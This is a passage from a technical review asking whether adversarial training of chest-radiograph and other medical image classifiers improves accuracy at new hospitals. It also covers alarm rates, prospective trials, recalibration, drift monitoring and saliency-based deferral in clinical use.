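The optimistic view is that classifiers fail under attack and at new hospitals for the same reason. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes this view as the prevailing one but disputes it. On this view, attacks succeed because networks rely on spurious correlations, the accidental associations behind shortcuts, which an attacker can manipulate. Shortcuts also cause errors at new hospitals, so a classifier that responded only to the disease would resist both problems.

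In *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, a review of more than 82 studies, Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier built on cause and effect should keep working at new hospitals, even when the scanners, patients and protocols change. They reason that the relation between a disease and its signs should be the same at every hospital, whereas the relation between pneumonia and, for example, a device marker is a coincidence in the training data. They admit that it is unclear when researchers can reliably identify causal relations across hospitals. It is also largely unverified whether today's networks learn causes or only correlations that happen to be stable.

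Adversarial training is much cruder than the causal methods in the review. It only penalises reliance on patterns that a small pixel change can alter, whether or not they are causal. The optimistic argument therefore works only if these patterns are mostly the same as the non-causal ones.

### Predicting pneumonia from fragile patterns alone

Mouton and colleagues tested the first premise. They call a learned pattern robust if it still indicates the same class after the worst change within the budget, and nonrobust if it then indicates another class. Nonrobust patterns usually look like noise to a person.

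To find out how much these patterns can predict on their own, they used a method that Ilyas and colleagues had developed for photographs:

1. They trained a network on the original images and kept the training images that it classified correctly.
2. For each of these images, they picked a class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD with ε = 4/255 to make the network answer with that class.
3. They labelled the altered image with the randomly chosen class.
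4. They trained a new network on these images and labels, then tested it on unaltered test images with their original labels.

To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary radiographs with random labels. Because the program chose the labels at random, visible opacities no longer predict them, and only the fragile patterns that PGD added do. If the new network does better than chance on real radiographs, it must have learned from those patterns.

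On PneumoniaMNIST, the new network's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, it was 59.2%, compared with 11%. The new networks also clearly beat chance on the other three tasks, which used retinal scans, CT slices and breast ultrasound. Mouton and colleagues trained every network from scratch, so the patterns cannot have come from earlier training on photographs.

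The first premise is therefore well supported, at least for images of 32 × 32 pixels. It is less clear what the fragile patterns in the radiographs are. An attack that pushes a clear radiograph towards "pneumonia" might brighten parts of the lung by up to four grey levels, very faintly imitating a real opacity. A network that learned this cue would do well on real pneumonia for a medically sound reason. The experiment does not show whether the fragile patterns are of this kind or are unrelated to the disease.

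### Gains under corruption, except on radiographs

Mouton and colleagues trained more networks with TRADES (β = 5, ten PGD steps) to test what adversarial training removes. The table shows these networks' balanced accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Images | Unaltered test images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue | 76.1 | 57.5 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest radiographs | 83.7 | 73.9 |
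| OctMNIST | Retinal scans | 72.6 | 59.0 |
| OrganSMNIST | CT slices | 73.7 | 67.9 |
| BreastMNIST | Breast ultrasound | 74.8 | 64.8 |

Ordinary networks got almost nothing right under the same attack, so adversarial training greatly reduced the reliance on fragile patterns. It did not eliminate that reliance, since the attack still lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by 6 to 19 points. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. On PneumoniaMNIST, the robust network scored only two points higher than the network that had learned from fragile patterns alone.

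On corrupted images, adversarial training raised balanced accuracy from 24.9% to 45.8% on PathMNIST and from 27.7% to 60.9% on OctMNIST. This is the best medical evidence that robustness to attacks carries over to ordinary image degradation. But the networks trained without it did very poorly on these images, and the OctMNIST result was barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Mouton and colleagues add that training on corrupted images, which they did not try, might narrow the gap.

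PneumoniaMNIST was the only dataset where the adversarially trained network was not the best on corrupted images. The network trained only on fragile patterns also did well on corrupted images, although it failed completely under attack. In these radiographs, a pattern that an attack can reverse by shifting pixels by four grey levels may still survive blur, noise and compression. This makes sense if the fragile cue is partly a faint opacity spread over many pixels, because random noise cancels out over a large area and blur barely changes a shape that broad.

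Mouton and colleagues recommend avoiding nonrobust patterns where developers expect the images to change and safety matters most. Their results support this advice for corrupted images on four of the five tasks, but not for pneumonia. None of the tests used images from another hospital.

### Fragile patterns and shortcuts overlap only partly

Whether a pattern is fragile depends on how large a pixel change it takes to reverse it. Whether it is a shortcut depends on why it predicts the label. All four combinations can occur on a chest radiograph:

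| | Survives a change of a few grey levels | Does not survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of pneumonia | A dense consolidation | The faint texture of an early infiltrate |
| Shortcut | The word "PORTABLE", a metal marker, the relative size of organs in an AP view | A trace of compression or image processing |

Adversarial training discourages a network from using the features in the right-hand column, whether they are shortcuts or signs of disease, but the network can still use all the features in the left-hand column.

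Nobody knows how much each kind of shortcut contributes to a typical pneumonia classifier's poor performance at new hospitals. Networks may recognise a hospital partly by faint traces of image processing, but the shortcuts known to have changed a classifier's answer, such as markers and shoulder position, are plainly visible.

### Why the network may rely more on the shortcut

Adversarial training can leave a visible shortcut in place or even shift weight onto it, as a linear classifier with two inputs shows. The first input measures a sign of pneumonia and averages +1 in patients with the disease and −1 in patients without it. The second measures a shortcut and averages +3 and −3 in the same groups. Within each group, the inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1. In the training data, the shortcut always agrees with the label.

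The best linear classifier weights each input in proportion to its average, so the shortcut gets three times the weight of the disease sign. Now let an attacker change each input by up to ε = 0.8 in the L∞ norm. The attacker moves both inputs against the correct answer, which lowers the averages from 1 and 3 to 0.2 and 2.2. The best weights under attack follow these reduced averages:

*w*_shortcut / *w*_disease = (3 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 11

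Subtracting the same amount from both averages shrinks the weaker signal by a larger proportion. If the two averages are swapped, so that the disease sign is the stronger signal, the subtraction lowers the ratio of shortcut to disease from 1/3 to 1/11. The table shows the effect on accuracy, including at a new hospital where the shortcut has the same distribution in sick and healthy patients, with an average of 0.

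| Stronger signal | Training | Weight ratio, shortcut to disease | Training hospital | Training hospital, under attack | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Ordinary | 3 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 62.4% |
| Shortcut | Adversarial | 11 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 53.6% |
| Disease | Ordinary | 1/3 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Disease | Adversarial | 1/11 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

When the shortcut is dominant, adversarial training slightly improves accuracy under attack but brings accuracy at the new hospital close to guessing. An internal test would not reveal the difference. When the disease sign is dominant, adversarial training helps at the new hospital, but the ordinary classifier loses little accuracy there anyway. An attack budget of 1 or more would remove the weaker signal altogether. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*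 proves a similar result for linear classifiers under an L∞ attack, where a feature whose average is smaller than the budget gets a weight of zero.

The size of the effect depends on how large the budget is relative to the weaker signal. In the example, the budget is 80% of the disease sign's average. Han and colleagues used a budget of 1.3 grey levels on radiographs. If an opacity were 40 levels brighter than its surroundings and a marker 200 levels brighter, subtracting 1.3 from each would raise the marker-to-opacity ratio only from 5 to about 5.1. The danger is greater for diffuse signs of only a few grey levels, because the same budget removes much of their signal. A deep network combines pixels in more complicated ways, so the linear example shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

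### When theory predicts harm and when it predicts a gain

Moayeri and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a different linear model. They predict a number instead of a class, and assume that the shortcut adds no information once the true signs, which they call core features, are known. Ordinary training with unlimited data would then ignore the shortcut. Adversarial training with an L1 or L2 budget gives it weight anyway. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.)

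Using a shortcut alongside a core feature can make a model more robust to an L2 attack, because the attacker must split a limited perturbation between the two. Suppose the two features nearly always have the same value. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each, and its predictions will hardly differ. An attacker limited to a perturbation of L2 size ε can shift the prediction by up to ε times the square root of the summed squared weights, which is ε in the first case and 0.71ε in the second.

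An L∞ attacker can change every feature by up to ε at once. The largest shift it can cause in the model's output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. When the shortcut and the core feature have the same scale, this is ε with or without the shortcut, so the shortcut offers no advantage. But if the shortcut's values are three times those of the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on the shortcut gives the same prediction, and the attacker can shift that prediction only a third as far. Moayeri and colleagues therefore expect L∞ training to increase reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut's scale exceeds that of the core features.

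They then simulated a new setting by adding random noise to the relation between the shortcuts and the core features. An adversarially trained model that could use all features was consistently more vulnerable to this change than one restricted to core features. They acknowledge as a limitation that their model keeps the two kinds of feature completely separate. On a radiograph, by contrast, the view changes how the lungs themselves look.

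Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied classification, as in the example above, but let the shortcut disagree with the label in some patients. They call the share of patients in whom the two agree ζ (zeta), so the shortcut is useless at 0.5 and perfect at 1. They measure each feature's separability, or how well it separates the classes, as the square of its average divided by its variance. In the example above, separability is 1 for the disease sign and 9 for the shortcut.

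Wang and colleagues found that when the shortcut nearly always agrees with the label and separates the classes better than the core feature, both L2 and L∞ perturbations can lower accuracy on data where the shortcut is no longer associated with the label. When the association is moderate, L∞ perturbations improve that accuracy over a broad range of separabilities. They can also improve it when the association is very strong, if the core feature separates the classes better than the shortcut. L2 perturbations gave no consistent gain.

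A rough calculation shows why a moderate association changes the outcome. If the shortcut in the earlier example agrees with the label in only 60% of patients, its average among patients with pneumonia is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. This is below the disease sign's average of 1, so subtracting the same budget from both removes a larger share of the shortcut's average.

These conditions imply different effects for different radiograph collections. In the COVID-19 collections that took positive and negative images from separate sources, the source is easy to recognise and perfectly predicts the label, so adversarial training could increase reliance on it. At Stanford, a network can recognise the view perfectly, but the view is only weakly associated with pneumonia, so L∞ training might slightly reduce reliance on it.

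The predictions are tentative because the evidence comes from artificial data with two features. To keep the mathematics manageable, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified procedure that trains one classifier, perturbs the data once, and trains a second classifier on the result. Experiments with the usual step-by-step training gave matching patterns. But they used a budget of only 0.01 for their theoretical maps, which would move the weight ratio in the example above from 3 to 3.02. They also say that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a developer could not easily check which case applies.

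### Natural changes in photographs

Researchers have tested the carry-over of robustness far more thoroughly on photographs than on radiographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They distinguished synthetic changes, made by altering existing images, from natural changes, which come from collecting new, unaltered images in a different way. Moving a classifier to a new hospital is a natural change in this sense.

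Their main contribution was a fairer way to compare networks. Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but only because it started from a higher level. Across ordinary networks, accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy on new images very well. Taori and colleagues fitted this relation, β, and defined the effective robustness of a network *f* as

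ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the new images. A positive value means that the network does better than its standard accuracy predicts. They also defined relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when developers add a protective method to the same network. A hospital choosing between two classifiers should care more about relative robustness, because effective robustness can rise while accuracy falls on both tests.

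Effective robustness to attacks was almost uncorrelated (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the standard test set. For corruption, the correlation was 0.24. Few methods helped on natural changes. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections, though even this gave small and inconsistent gains.

Adversarial training helped with some natural changes. One test scored networks on their worst answer among neighbouring video frames that looked nearly identical to people, which resembles an attack limited to small perturbations. On one of the two video collections, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points. They lost less accuracy than expected for such weak networks, but an ordinary network was still more accurate on the difficult frames. On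 ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network with an additional denoising component beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. Adversarial training may therefore help when an object's texture changes but its shape stays the same.

Moayeri and colleagues later tested image changes that preserve shortcuts separately from changes that break them. They compared ordinary ResNets with 20 adversarially trained ones, covering two network sizes, two perturbation norms and five perturbation budgets. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, both kinds of network kept roughly the same share of their standard accuracy. On ObjectNet, where people photographed household objects in unusual positions and against unfamiliar backgrounds, the adversarially trained networks lost a larger share than the ordinary ones.

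Blurring a radiograph blurs both the lungs and the corner marker, but the marker still predicts the label. The gains that Mouton and colleagues found on corrupted images are therefore not evidence that a network has stopped using shortcuts.

Moayeri and colleagues found that the choice of norm matters. They placed objects on backgrounds from their own class or from a random class. Accuracy dropped more than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten networks trained with an L2 budget, but for only five of the ten trained with an L∞ budget. In a test with land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the gap between the two groups grew in all ten L2 networks and in six of the ten L∞ networks. L∞ is the usual choice for radiographs, and its results are close to an even split. They are good evidence that adversarial training does not reliably remove shortcuts, but weaker evidence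 that the L∞ version makes networks depend on them more.

Larger comparisons have not shown that robustness to perturbation carries over to real-world changes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 ImageNet models on seven collections of changed images, four of them natural. For a given network design, adversarial training lowered performance on most of these collections. Adversarially trained networks relied more on shape and less on fine texture, as people do, but these features generalised poorly to real-world changes. The study used plain accuracy for most collections, so part of the loss may reflect these networks' lower accuracy on unchanged images. Pretraining on more data helped, in agreement with Taori and colleagues.

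*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) seems more favourable. Among 6,466 network designs for small photographs, those with higher accuracy under attack also tended to do better on every kind of corruption except changes of contrast. However, the study compares different designs, so it doesn't show that adversarial training caused the improvement. The exception matters for radiology because contrast varies with the machine and its settings. Adversarial training alone also failed to protect Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' radiograph classifiers against higher contrast.

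### Perturbations that resemble a change of hospital

Adversarial training may perturb the wrong thing. *PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) keeps the min-max idea but perturbs an image's Fourier phase instead of its pixels. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Amplitudes mostly capture brightness, contrast and texture, while phases carry most of the information about where things are.

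For each training image, the program uses a Fourier transform to split the brightness channel into waves. It keeps their amplitudes fixed and changes their phases in five steps to raise the classifier's loss. It limits how far each phase can move and takes larger steps for the waves that affect the loss most. One step can shift a wave by up to about 3% of its wavelength. The program then converts the result back into an image and trains the network on the original and altered versions with equal weight. It does not limit the change to any single pixel, so shifting a wave can alter the image far more than the perturbations of one or two grey levels that researchers have used on radiographs.

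Sharshar and colleagues tested the method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five medical centres, and on four collections of retinal photographs. They trained on one source and tested on all the others. The table shows average accuracy (%) on the unseen sources for some of the training sources.

| Training source | Ordinary training | Phase perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, centre 1 | 58.8 | 74.3 |
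| Camelyon17, centre 2 | 52.1 | 74.3 |
| Camelyon17, centre 3 | 48.2 | 60.0 |
| Camelyon17, centre 4 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| Retinal photographs, Aptos | 37.0 | 45.0 |
| Retinal photographs, Messidor-2 | 35.6 | 43.3 |

With several training sources, the average rose from 77.9% to 85.7% on Camelyon17 and from 51.8% to 58.1% on the retinal photographs. Both tests involved real changes of hospital or source, so the results show that training on the right kind of worst-case changes can help at unfamiliar hospitals.

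The size of the gain depends on the comparison. Ordinary training on a single centre performed close to chance on the two-class tissue images. For training on centre 2, the gain was about 22 points over ordinary training but only about 2 over the strongest competing method, which varies Fourier amplitudes. For centre 4, a different competing method was slightly better. The main comparisons also leave out PGD training on pixels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from perturbing phase and how much from worst-case training in general.

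Sharshar and colleagues' explanation for the gain is less convincing than the gain itself. They argue that hospitals differ mainly in amplitude and that phase carries the anatomy. But attacking one kind of information should make a network rely more on the other, as in the linear example, so attacking phase should push it towards amplitude, the part they expect to change between hospitals. The network may instead learn coarse arrangements that survive small phase shifts, but the accuracy figures alone cannot confirm this.

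Neither dataset closely resembles chest radiographs. Tissue images differ between centres mainly in staining, and a method that handles those differences may not handle changes in view, patient age or disease frequency. Phase perturbation could also move or blur the edge of a small infiltrate, making the original label less reliable.

Adding small random changes to training images is not enough to improve accuracy on new scanners. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested this by training networks on CT and MRI images with different amounts of Gaussian noise, then testing them on images from other manufacturers' scanners. Even at low levels, noise never improved accuracy on the other scanners, and it reduced accuracy on the original ones. The paper describes adversarial training as a special case of the same idea. This is only loosely true, because adversarial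 changes are chosen to mislead the network, but the result removes one simple reason to expect robustness to carry over to new hospitals.

### The direct evidence on radiographs

Very little research tests whether robustness to perturbation carries over to new hospitals for chest radiographs, and even less does so for pneumonia. Han and colleagues ran the one substantial external test of adversarial training. Their adversarially trained networks, trained on Stanford images, showed no visible advantage on NIH images and a small disadvantage for some findings. Mouton and colleagues found no advantage on corrupted PneumoniaMNIST images. Neither result supports carry-over, but the two studies cover few networks and perturbation budgets, and only one involves a second institution.

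Han and colleagues could have found no gain for several reasons. The perturbation budget may have been too small to suppress the traces that differ between hospitals, or the networks may have relied on larger shortcuts. Adversarial training may also have removed both some shortcuts and some faint signs of disease, with the two effects cancelling out. The AUC at the second institution is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

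Results from one external collection also give only limited support for a general claim. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that an advantage under one degree of change can disappear when the same kind of change becomes slightly stronger. A network that does well at a hospital with similar machines might therefore do badly at one where the images differ a little more.

Researchers could get better evidence from existing data. They could train the same network on CheXpert with several perturbation budgets, from zero to about eight grey levels, repeat each run with different random seeds, and test every version on MIMIC-CXR for AUC and calibration. They could also vary the association between view and pneumonia in the training images, as Janizek and colleagues did. If Wang and colleagues' theory applies to radiographs, L∞ training should help on MIMIC-CXR when the association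 is moderate and may hurt when it is nearly perfect.

Such an experiment should include a network trained to hide the radiograph's view from an adversary, since this confounder-adversarial training has already raised the pneumonia AUC in Boston. It should also include networks trained on images with ordinary changes in contrast and brightness. Adversarial training against perturbations would have to outperform all of these, as well as the ordinary network, to justify its extra computation.

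## What clinical use demands beyond external accuracy

A high AUC at a new hospital means that the classifier ranks radiographs well there. But doctors see which images the program has flagged, not the ranking, and how useful those flags are depends on the threshold, what share of patients have pneumonia, and what the doctors do next.

### How many alarms are right

A classifier can have the same AUC at two hospitals even if far fewer of its positive calls are correct at one of them. Suppose its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 80%. At a hospital where 34% of radiographs show pneumonia, it flags 306 of the 340 pneumonia images in every 1,000 and 132 of the 660 others, so about 70% of its positive calls are correct. At a hospital where 1% of radiographs show pneumonia, it flags 9 of the 10 pneumonia images and 198 of the 990 others, so only about 4% are correct. Zech and colleagues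 found pneumonia label rates close to these at Mount Sinai and the NIH, respectively.

Specificity at the second hospital would have to reach 99.1%, with no loss of sensitivity, for half of the alarms there to be correct. Raising the threshold is unlikely to achieve this.

When a disease is rare, a negative result is less reassuring than it looks. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes a program tested on 346 emergency radiographs, four of which showed a pneumothorax. The program found three of the four, and 99.7% of its negative calls were right. If it had called every radiograph negative, 98.8% of those calls would still have been right.

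A threshold chosen at one hospital can also fail at another, even if the model still ranks images well. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH images and tested them on radiographs from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, the DenseNet still ranked images for oedema with an AUC of 0.83. But at the threshold chosen on NIH images, its sensitivity for oedema fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one case in 121. The vision transformer detected none. For collapsed lung tissue, the transformer's sensitivity rose from 49.5% to 70.0%. Lowering every threshold by the same amount would therefore have helped detect oedema but produced needless false alarms for collapsed lung tissue.

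### A commercial system at four hospitals

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested hChestXR, a product certified for sale in Europe, at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50. They used past radiographs of 940 adults from three hospitals in Turkey and one in Bulgaria. One of the system's seven target findings is consolidation or opacity, the usual sign of pneumonia. All the patients had had a chest CT, which for this finding was within two days of the radiograph. An image counted as positive only if the CT confirmed the finding and the readers could see it on the radiograph. A flag counted as correct only if the system had marked the right place.

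The system detected consolidation or opacity with 77% sensitivity and 82% specificity. It raised 15 false alarms per 100 examinations, and 49% of its alarms were correct.

The share of correct alarms ranged from 7% to 72% across the four hospitals. The lowest figure must come from the Istanbul hospital, where only 14 of 299 patients had the finding. The published ranges imply that the system found 6 of those 14 and raised about 77 false alarms. The low disease rate explains only part of the 7%, because about 17% of the alarms there would have been correct if the system had matched its average sensitivity and specificity. Fourteen patients are too few to establish the sensitivity (the 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 14 is about 21% to 67%), but the low specificity of 73% is based on 285 patients.

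In routine use, fewer than 49% of alarms would probably be correct. Doctors order a CT for patients they are worried about, so a study that requires a CT selects sicker people. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, a similar study of 920 emergency patients, three quarters had at least one of the eight findings the researchers looked for.

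Basar and colleagues had only the system's yes-or-no answers, not the underlying scores, so they could not measure calibration or test whether another threshold would have worked better. A hospital that receives only yes-or-no answers has the same problem and cannot correct the threshold itself.

Human readers can raise far fewer false alarms than AI programs. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* compared three programs with radiograph readers in lung cancer screening. The programs made between 6.5 and 14.7 false-positive detections per 100 examinations, and the human first readers made 0.2.

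### Prospective studies

A retrospective test can measure a program's errors, but finding out whether doctors make better decisions with the program takes a prospective study, which enrols patients as they arrive. Few such studies exist for pneumonia. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia* names a study of 117 ultrasound examinations in children as one of the few that were both prospective and multicentre. For radiographs, it describes a model that distinguishes ordinary pneumonia from COVID-19. The model had an AUC of 0.79 and was tested in a prospective pilot.

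A larger trial is under way in Brazil. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (da Silva, de Andrade et al., 2026) describes the protocol for LuAna, a system developed with the Brazilian Ministry of Health to help general practitioners read chest radiographs. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which doctors in all nine cities begin without the system and each city switches to it in a randomly chosen month. The researchers can compare each city with itself before the switch and with cities that have not yet switched, which helps separate the system's effect from seasonal changes.

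After the switch, a doctor first records a reading without help. The system then shows a score and a heatmap, and the doctor may revise the reading. Thoracic radiologists provide the reference diagnosis. The main outcome is doctors' accuracy with the system compared with usual practice, which is more relevant to a hospital than the program's accuracy alone. Da Silva and colleagues fixed the model and its thresholds for the whole trial. They began collecting data in January 2026 and expect to publish results by January 2027.

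Their earlier tests on stored images are encouraging. For consolidation, the AUC was 0.78 in the internal test and 0.92 in an external test on 1,092 radiographs, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. A rise of this size at a new site is unusual. The external images may have been easier or their labels more accurate, since thoracic radiologists had read 586 of them twice. The reported accuracy of 0.74 implies that about 16% of the images showed consolidation and that a little over a third of the positive results were correct. If 5% of a clinic's patients had consolidation, about one in seven positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

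Another large trial shows that hospitals can randomise the use of such systems. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports on LungIMPACT, which ran at five English hospital trusts from July 2023 to December 2024 and covered more than 90,000 radiographs, according to Luis and colleagues, whose own study appears below. The researchers randomised by day whether radiographs that the program marked as suspicious moved to the front of the queue. The people writing the reports could see the program's marks on all days, so the trial could measure the effect of reordering the queue but not whether the marks made the readings more accurate. It also studied lung cancer, not pneumonia.

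No prospective study appears to have tested a pneumonia classifier trained adversarially or on mixed images. The evidence for both methods comes from stored images, mostly from public collections.

### How doctors respond to the output

Doctors may come to rely on a program more as they get used to it. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested this at two large UK National Health Service trusts in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Eight readers each accepted or rejected a commercial program's output on 180 radiographs over ten sessions in three months.

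At one site, where the readers were experienced radiographers working in dedicated sessions, agreement with the program did not change. At the other, where trainee radiologists fitted the task around their normal duties, agreement rose from about 71% in the first session to about 83% in the tenth, according to the fitted model. The trainees may have become less critical or learned when the program was right. Luis and colleagues had no reference diagnoses, so they could not tell which. With four readers per site, the difference between sites could also come from the individuals rather than their working conditions.

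Better detection also may not bring the savings that buyers expect. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) concludes from an online simulation with emergency physicians that alerts redirected chest CT use but did not reduce it. The systematic review mentioned above cites a study of 18,680 radiographs in which a program shortened reading time by 1.5 seconds per examination, and only for images it had not flagged.

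### Testing and recalibrating on local images

Before using a classifier, a hospital can run it on its own past radiographs and compare the output with radiologists' diagnoses. The main difficulty is finding enough images that show pneumonia. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 of them. Staff would need to label about 400 radiographs to find that many if 34% show the disease, and nearly 14,000 if 1% do. They can instead search old reports for likely cases, but the sample will then contain a higher share of pneumonia than the hospital normally sees, and they must correct for this when estimating how many of the classifier's positive results will be right.

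The same images can be used for recalibration, which converts the classifier's score *p* into a new score *p*′:

logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*)

The hospital chooses *a* and *b* so that the new scores match the frequency of pneumonia in its own data. Changing *a* raises or lowers all the scores, and changing *b* makes them more or less extreme. If only the disease rate has changed, *b* is 1 and *a* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new odds of pneumonia to the old odds. If the model moves from a hospital with a pneumonia rate of 34% to one with a rate of 1%, *a* is −3.93 and a score of 0.90 becomes 0.15.

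As long as *b* is positive, recalibration leaves the images in the same order, so it cannot improve the AUC. It also cannot reduce false alarms without reducing sensitivity. The correction also goes out of date. If pneumonia becomes five times as common in winter, scores calibrated in summer will be too low.

### Monitoring for drift

A classifier that passed its local test can deteriorate later. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists changes in patients, equipment, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) note that hospitals have published few accounts of how they monitor for this, and describe monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019.

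Luis and colleagues' platform runs inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a central dashboard. It monitors the images, the program's answers, and how well those answers agree with doctors. The first two can be monitored without diagnoses.

To monitor the images, the method uses a pretrained network to turn each radiograph into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the average. It marked 78 of 898 radiographs as unusual, and Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had a real problem, most often poor positioning. This is useful for quality control, but the number of marked images is not evidence of drift, because they set the cut-off slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, which meant that nearly a tenth would be marked whether or not the images had changed.

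The platform estimates the probability *p* that the program will report a finding in a patient of a given age and sex, then checks whether positive answers have become too common. To detect a doubling of the odds of a positive answer, it keeps a running total, adding ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*) for each positive answer and subtracting ln(1 + *p*) for each negative one. If *p* is 0.10, a positive answer adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total tends to fall while the program behaves as expected and to rise once the odds have doubled. When it crosses a limit, staff investigate.

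Most findings were stable, but the platform signalled drift for three findings from one program and one from the other. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because each of the many charts had about a 5% chance of a false signal. The study was a simulation with stored images, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform. The researchers lost the second site's data on images and answers because the platform deleted it after 30 days.

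Even a perfect chart of this kind would track how often the program reports pneumonia, not how often it is right. An influenza outbreak would trigger a signal even though the program was working properly. A new scanner that hid some opacities and created false ones elsewhere might not trigger a signal, because the missed cases and false positives could offset each other.

Radiologists therefore still have to check some images, including some that the program did not flag. This matters most when a program reports normal radiographs on its own, because nobody else would notice a missed case. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the images called normal. If they read 300 and find no missed pneumonia, they can be 95% confident that the program misses it in fewer than about 1% of the images it calls normal. Nearly 100 cases could still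 be missed among 10,000 such images.

### Doubtful cases and saliency maps

A hospital can also have the program defer, or pass a case to a doctor without giving an answer, when the program is likely to be wrong. Deferral requires a signal that identifies likely errors without using the true diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues compared two such signals, the classifier's confidence and its saliency map. They measured confidence by the margin, which is the distance between an image's logit and the threshold's logit.

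The margin helped modestly in separating wrong flags from right ones. In Hanoi the DenseNet raised 1,160 flags across 12 findings, and 57% of them were wrong. Among the half with the largest margins, 42% were wrong. Deferring the other half would have sent 580 flags to a radiologist, about 412 of them wrong and 168 right. This would have caught most of the errors, but about 244 would have remained among the flags that weren't deferred.

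The idea behind using saliency maps is that a network looking outside the chest is probably making a mistake. Chapagai and colleagues expressed this as a number, which they call enrichment:

*E* = (share of the map's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, *E* is 1.5. If the map is spread evenly over the image, *E* is 1.

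The DenseNet's maps had a median enrichment between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and wrong flags. On NIH images, enrichment distinguished correct flags from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.48), while the margin had an AUC of 0.65. In Hanoi, the AUCs were 0.62 for enrichment and 0.69 for the margin.

Chapagai and colleagues then built an error detector from the margin and from how much the score changed when they mirrored the image. They fitted it on NIH patients, with and without enrichment. Adding enrichment did not help at any site, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 in AUC. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, it lowered the detector's AUC by 0.023. On NIH images, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the detector rated them as more likely to be errors. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right. Much of this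 reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital.

The DenseNet's design helps explain the result. Before negative values are removed, the values in its map sum to the network's score for the finding, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, which is usually somewhere in the chest whether a confident alarm is correct or false.

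Chapagai and colleagues used networks with ordinary training, so their study does not directly test the clearer maps that Han and colleagues obtained with adversarial training. Even so, checking that a map lay within the lungs would not have exposed most of these errors, because the maps for wrongly flagged images already lay within the chest. They tested only one way of summarising a map and did not study how radiologists use maps. Their results still give doctors in trials such as LuAna, who see a heatmap beside the score, a reason not to treat a plausible heatmap as confirmation of the score.

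With labelled images from the new hospital, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings in some cases, raising AUC by 0.024 to 0.052. Chapagai and colleagues think these images are better used to adjust thresholds and confidence scores, and the oedema result supports this view.

### What regulators ask about robustness

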